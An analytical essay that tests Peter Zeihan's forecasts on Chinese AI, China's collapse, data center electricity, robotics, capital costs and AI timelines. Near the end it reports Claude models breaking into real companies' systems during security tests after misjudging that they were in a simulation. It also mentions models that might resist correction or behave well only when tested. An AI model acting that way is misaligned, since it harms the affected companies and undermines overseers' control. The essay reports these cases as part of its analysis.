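Chinese AI models haven't fallen far behind American ones, which suggests that bad chips aren't enough to shut China out of AI. In November 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download and run it. In December Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Alibaba says its Qwen4-Max, also from November, rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg, but Alibaba hasn't released the weights. The best American models are still ahead.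 In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

The gap is so small partly because Chinese companies don't depend on Chinese chips. They bought H800s legally, and Huawei had its stock of chips from TSMC. Other chips arrived illegally. AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reported that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. By Zeihan's rule of thumb that would be about 750,000 GPUs, far more than he thought smugglers could manage. Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy if the data center was in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

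They have also got more out of each chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, for each token, so it takes much less computation to train and run than a model that uses them all. They may also have caught up partly by copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of collecting millions of its models' answers to train their own.

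The smuggling and renting also supports Zeihan's argument, because Chinese companies wouldn't go to that much trouble if domestic chips were good enough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The controls seem to hurt, but so far they have delayed China by months, whereas Zeihan expected them to keep it out altogether.

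On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Data centers now need a license if they use such chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most exports of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries now also require a license. Data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may start training their models at home and running them abroad. If they do, the models they release in late 2027 will be a much better test of Zeihan's argument than today's.

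### Forecasting China's collapse

Zeihan's bigger reason for discounting Chinese AI is that he doesn't expect China to survive in its present form. The Stratfor forecast he worked on in 2010 predicted that China's economy would collapse by 2020, but according to official figures it grew every year. His 2014 book predicted "the collapse of Europe and China" and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* notes, put it within the next fifteen years, or by 2029. In June 2025 he told The Prof G Pod to expect the "disassociation of China as a unified industrialized nation state within the decade". Before Trump returned to office, he said, he would have guessed about eight years.

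He made a much shorter-term forecast at about the same time, in a set of videos published with *Xi Purges Chinese Military of Corruption…Kinda*. Trump's tariffs had briefly brought trade with China close to zero, and Zeihan expected nationwide U.S. shortages of most everyday goods, except electronics, within five weeks. Those shortages did not occur. "The Chinese system is breaking," he said in another of those videos. "It's going away." China finished 2025 with a record trade surplus of about $1.2 trillion.

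Scott Galloway, the host of The Prof G Pod, asked Zeihan why China had told Trump to "pound sand" if it was so fragile. Zeihan replied that no trade deal could save China anyway, and that Xi Jinping had purged so many officials that he might not know how bad things were. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, offers the simpler explanation that China had leverage. It restricted exports of critical minerals that American industry needed, and soon afterwards Trump lowered tariffs and let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Zeihan is right that China depends heavily on trade, but he gives too little weight to how much other countries depend on China.

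His case about population is much stronger, because the decline is fast. China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, the fewest since the Communists took power, and its population fell for the fourth year running. The true numbers may be worse. Zeihan says doctors and local officials have inflated the counts of young children because their funding depends on them, and that the official population figure is at least 100 million too high. China's statistics bureau doesn't accept that, but Yi Fuxian, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has argued that the overcount is about 130 million.

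Even so, Zeihan goes well beyond that evidence. He told Galloway that China had more people over 53 than under 53. The United Nations puts the median age at about 40. Removing 100 million people under 25 from the official population of 1.4 billion would raise the median only to 42 or 43. Raising it to 53 would require removing more than 400 million younger people, which is close to the highest estimate Zeihan mentions, half a billion. If they were all under 40, only about six million people would be left at each age below 40, yet more than 13 million signed up for China's university entrance exam in 2025.

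Ageing alone is also too slow to break up a country by 2035. The UN expects China's working-age population to shrink by about a quarter by 2050, or roughly 1 percent a year. Noah Smith's complaint that Zeihan's forecasts depend little on demographics applies here, since a collapse that soon would need something sudden, such as a war, a blockade or a political crisis. Zeihan does expect trade to break down, and neither 2029 nor 2035 has arrived. But his first deadline was 2020, and he has since moved it back by fifteen years.

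## Data center electricity, ageing workforces and the dangers of AI

American AI companies have better chips than their Chinese rivals but are short of electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats power as the tightest limit on how much computing the United States can add. A traditional data center needs 5 to 10 megawatts, while an AI site can need more than 100, according to *Data Centers* (2025), a University of Georgia report. Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers* cites a Pew survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. Trump responded that places without them would end up "backwards and poor," according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

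### How much power, and from where

In *Trump Might Be Onto Something with Data Center Energy*, apparently from October 2026, Zeihan said that the AI data centers that developers had proposed would require the United States to expand its power grid by about 25 percent. He said such an expansion would normally take 30 years at best.

Zeihan's figure of 25 percent is at the high end of the forecasts. In *Data centers need a lot of energy*, Jacobson (2026) collected projections that put data centers at 9 to 25 percent of US electricity demand at various dates between 2028 and 2050, though Poynter (2026) gives the low end as 6 percent. Those are shares of demand, whereas Zeihan was talking about growth. If data centers use 5 of every 100 units today and other demand stays flat, they would have to use 30 units, or 24 percent of the total, for demand to grow to 125. Zeihan also counts every proposed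 project, approved or not. Developers often ask several utilities about power for the same project, so the real increase will probably be smaller.

Zeihan's 30-year figure doesn't fit the historical record. He says the country hasn't had to expand its grid meaningfully since the 1970s, but according to the US Energy Information Administration, generation grew 25 percent between 1990 and 2000, from about 3,040 to 3,800 terawatt-hours. Growth stalled after about 2007, and buyers of large gas turbines now wait years for delivery, so another 25 percent increase could take longer.

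Zeihan thinks data centers need gas, coal or nuclear power because they run day and night. He says an all-green site would need generating capacity of six or seven times its own demand, plus an enormous battery. That's reasonable for solar. A solar farm in a sunny state produces about a quarter of its peak output on average, so a site would need capacity of about four times its demand to generate as much as it uses over a year, and more to get through winter. But few owners need to run entirely on green power. A 2024 study by Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids estimated that an off-grid site could get 90 percent of its power from solar and batteries for about $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas.

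Demand is also more flexible than he assumes. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for about 0.25% of the year.

In *Data Centers: A Necessary Evil…Kinda*, from around the same time, Zeihan went further and said that no data center "runs on solar or wind at all". This is false. In 2025 the battery recycler Redwood Materials began powering a small AI data center in Nevada with solar panels and used car batteries, and a German company, windCORES, runs servers inside wind turbine towers. These projects are tiny, but ordinary data centers also use whatever mix of power supplies the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that renewables, including hydropower, supplied about 24 percent of the electricity American data centers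 used, and gas more than 40 percent. Zeihan is right that the biggest new sites rely heavily on gas.

Zeihan considers small modular nuclear reactors, which he expects to produce about 50 megawatts each, so a one-gigawatt data center would need twenty. He says nobody has built a prototype, which is true of the United States. But he also says the designs go up to 300 megawatts, and four of those would be enough. One conventional reactor like the two Georgia Power finished in 2023 and 2024 would also be enough, although each of those took about a decade to build.

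### Cooling

Zeihan also says that cooling takes over half of a data center's electricity and that little can change this before 2030. The usual measure of such overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. If cooling took more than half, the PUE would be above 2. Google reports an average of 1.09, which means that cooling and everything else that isn't computing use about 8 percent of the electricity. Surveys by the Uptime Institute, which include many older sites, find an average of about 1.55, which puts that share at about 35 percent. The IEA puts cooling alone at about 7 percent in efficient large data centers and above 30 percent in inefficient ones.

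Cooling is also changing faster than Zeihan expects. In January 2026 Nvidia said that its Rubin chips could run on cooling water at 45 degrees Celsius, warm enough for many sites to do without chillers, the machines that use most of the cooling power. People also complain about data centers' water use. In Bateman and Masley (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Andy Masley argues that data centers aren't especially resource-intensive, and that one bestselling book overstated AI's water use a thousandfold. Zeihan is more worried than Masley, but he distinguishes older systems, which evaporate water constantly, from newer closed ones, which mostly need filling once.

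### Making data centers supply their own power

Zeihan made the October video because Trump posted that large data centers should generate their own power and send any surplus to the grid. Zeihan called this "not a horrible idea". It would put the noisy buildings next to power plants and away from towns, and make the richest companies in the country pay for new generation. His reservations were mostly political. Power would have to flow both ways across the boundaries of local utilities, which he said "absolutely requires an act of Congress", and he thought letting one industry run its own power supply raised reasonable fears of oligarchy.

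Some of this is already happening without Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI has run its Memphis data centers partly on its own gas turbines, and in December 2025 federal regulators ordered PJM, the largest US grid operator, to write rules for data centers built beside power plants. Trump exaggerated when he claimed in another post that every AI plant under construction was building its own generators. Zeihan is also wrong to warn that a state with a green mandate is "never going to get a data center." Virginia passed a law in 2020 requiring its main utilities to go carbon-free by mid-century, and it has more data center capacity than any other state.

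Zeihan thinks the public opposition is genuine, not a Chinese influence campaign, but that opponents forget what data centers do. Phone calls, bank accounts, email and supermarket orders all pass through them. Without them, he says, about 10 million Americans would have to go back to handling paperwork. That is a good argument against closing data centers, but a much weaker one for building new ones. Supermarkets were already ordering by computer in 2014. *Data Centers* puts the electricity used by American data center servers at about 30 terawatt-hours that year and 100 in 2023, and attributes the growth largely to AI computers.

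In *Why Space and Data Centers Don't Go Together*, from July 2026, Zeihan dismissed orbital data centers. He said a one-gigawatt site would need about 500 launches of SpaceX's Starship, radiation shielding, constant repairs, and tens or even hundreds of square kilometers of radiators, because a vacuum insulates. His radiator figure is far too high. A panel at room temperature radiates about 800 watts per square meter from its two sides combined, so the site would need a little over one square kilometer of panels if they stayed edge-on to the sun.

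### Office workers, electricians and robots

In a video from summer 2024, Zeihan answered a viewer who asked whether AI could make up for the retiring baby boomers. He said "maybe", but mostly argued that it could not. He said AI helps with office work, such as that of paralegals, researchers and editors, while the United States is short of electricians, welders and people to repair power lines. Helping those workers would take mobile robots, which he expected in the 2040s.

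Zeihan was right about which jobs AI would reach first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Young software developers did worst. The effect on the whole economy is still small. EconoFact's interview with the economist Jed Kolko, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), describes AI as visible in share prices, investment and electricity demand but "not very much in labor markets".

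The shortage of tradespeople is real too, and AI is making it worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow 9 percent between 2024 and 2034, about three times as fast as employment overall, and data centers need a lot of electricians.

Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier and over half of them in China. Most repeat the same motion in the same place. Zeihan means machines that can move around and handle new situations. In *The Automation of War Drags On*, he lists mobility, stability and power supply among the obstacles. Such machines have started to appear. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines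 with a 96 percent success rate. This was a proof of concept, and packing parts indoors is much easier than fixing a power line after a storm. Still, a forecast of the 2040s now looks too late for factory work.

Zeihan has another objection that better robots wouldn't remove. In a December 2025 interview about China, summarized in Spoken Goods' *The New World Order Is Here* (2025), he argued that robots can fill gaps in production but can't buy the products or raise children. Shortform's *The New World Order Is Here* adds that they pay no taxes. The point about children stands, but the other two depend on who gets the income the robots produce. Their owners can spend it, and the government can tax it and give the money to people who will spend it. Chinese households consume only about 40 percent of what the economy produces, more because so little of the national income reaches them than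 because of their age.

### Japan's robot program

By the late summer of 2026 Zeihan was more hopeful. Japan had announced a program to develop its own AI model for robots in factories, farms, hospitals and warehouses. In *Can AI-Driven Robots Save Japan?*, Zeihan said the program would buy about 28,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and put them in a 140-megawatt data center. Developers would use them to train a model that connects vision and language with physical action. They would then shrink the model to fit on simpler chips inside each robot, because a robot that had to wait for a distant data center would be too slow. The robots would still send back data to improve the next version.

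Japan is in line behind the big American buyers, so Zeihan didn't expect the chips before the second quarter of 2027 or a finished model before about New Year 2028. If the model works, he said, it may be a "partial, partial solution" to a worldwide shortage of workers. This forecast is still cautious, but it puts useful robots more than a decade earlier than he had previously predicted. It also softens his older view that automation costs too much to rescue Japan.

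Japan does need the help, as its population fell for the fourteenth year running in 2024, Gioino (2026) reports in *'No one's raising their hand'*. But Zeihan's figure of more than 11 million missing workers "as soon as 2030" seems to be ten years early. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese research group, projected a shortage of 3.4 million in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. Zeihan also says robots are Japan's only option because the country won't accept foreigners, but it had 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, nearly three times as many as ten years before. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues more modestly that ageing pushes Japanese companies to develop new technology but that robots alone don't solve the problem.

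### The server farms and the money

In the 2024 video about the boomers, Zeihan also said that massive server farms for AI were "probably not going to happen this decade", and might not happen in the next one either. That same summer, xAI switched on Colossus, a data center in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks its successor, Colossus 2, first among operating sites, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment. By Zeihan's rule of half a million GPUs per gigawatt, that is enough for more than 470,000 GPUs. In another 2024 video, he described a server farm as 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs in a room.

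In that other video, Zeihan made a better forecast but gave a bad reason for it. He thought data centers' power use might triple because a shortage of good chips would force companies to use older ones that waste electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also projected in 2024 that American data centers would use roughly two to three times as much electricity in 2028 as in 2023, but because companies would install so many new AI chips.

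Zeihan's second reason to expect little building was that the money would run out. In the second part of *The Death of the US Tech Sector*, posted by mid-January 2026, he said that two-thirds of the boomers had retired and moved most of their savings out of stocks and bonds. Technology companies spend for years before they earn anything, so they need cheap capital, and he said capital already cost four or five times as much as it had five years earlier. He expected fewer and smaller breakthroughs.

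His figure fits the US government's borrowing costs. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds averaged about 0.9 percent in 2020 and 4.3 percent in 2025. But yields jumped in 2022 mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and rates for medium-grade corporate borrowers less than doubled between 2020 and 2025. The boomers also haven't left the stock market, as they still own about half of the shares held by American households.

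Spending has risen instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever.

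AI shares then fell, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. It didn't list retirement among their worries. But the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their businesses bring in. Companies that once paid for data centers out of profits will have to borrow more, so the cost of capital will matter more to them than it did when Zeihan made the video.

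### Judgment, and how much time there is

Zeihan had used the same shortage of money and young workers to argue that advanced AI was a long way off. In *Is the AI Revolution Here?*, apparently from 2023, he divided AI into two kinds. General AI, which he compared to Skynet from the *Terminator* films, could look at a situation, come up with a solution and act on it. He said he knew of nobody, "even Elon Musk", who expected it before 2050, and his own guess was 2060, 2070 or later. He described applied AI, the kind that already existed, as a long list of if-then instructions that failed whenever something unexpected turned up, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it.

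Musk told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. The if-then description fits the expert systems of the 1980s, but not language models, which learn patterns from examples. As for stop signs, Waymo's driverless taxis gave about 15 million rides in 2025. Zeihan still doubts that self-driving cars will spread widely. In *George Jetson Would Be Disappointed with Autonomous Vehicles*, he cites lost subsidies, lithium processing and coming chip shortages as obstacles, and says he thinks convoys of trucks are more promising.

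General AI has arrived in a rough form by Zeihan's own definition. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Zeihan granted that AI was good at calculus, but finding a proof like that requires judging which of countless approaches are worth pursuing. In Utah, a pilot program that began in October lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, although doctors approve the first hundred prescriptions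 and review later ones.

AI models' judgment is often poor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models wrongly discounted evidence that they weren't.

Experts disagree about how soon AI will match people at everything. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects it to take longer than many others in the field do, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Even that is at least twenty years earlier than Zeihan's guess.

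Zeihan also offered the reassurance that society had time. In the 2024 video on chips, he called the coming shortage "a borderline good thing" because it gave the country "another 15 years to figure out the fine print" before AI became overwhelming. It was sensible to want more time, but the shortage he predicted didn't provide it. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026.

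### Cyberattacks and alignment

Zeihan is also calm about cyberattacks. After hackers hit at least 30 local governments in Minnesota in the summer of 2026, he argued in *Why I Don't Worry About Cyberattacks for the Most Part* that nobody could bring down the whole United States that way. Since the Reagan administration, he said, the National Security Agency has handled offense, while every company, town and agency has handled its own defense. An attacker would therefore have to break into thousands of power grids and water districts one at a time, and even China never had enough people for that. Neighboring utilities would also disconnect from the ones under attack as soon as they noticed. Zeihan (2024) made a similar argument about electricity in *Is the U.S. Power Grid at High Alert?*

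Dispersal helps, but Americans share more systems than he acknowledges. Most of the country's utilities are connected to one of three large grids, and thousands of organizations rely on the same software and suppliers. In February 2024 criminals broke into one company, Change Healthcare, and disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country for weeks.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest OpenAI models can take over a well-defended simulated company network without human help, which further weakens the argument about manpower. Zeihan did call it an open question whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and he noted that Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses for either side.

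Zeihan doesn't seem to have discussed AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The dangers he describes in his videos and interviews are that AI will take jobs, use personal data, help hackers or be controlled by a few owners. He doesn't ask whether a model might resist correction or behave well only when it detects a test, or how people could supervise systems that work faster than anyone can check. If AI with real judgment were coming in 2060, he could reasonably leave those questions for later.
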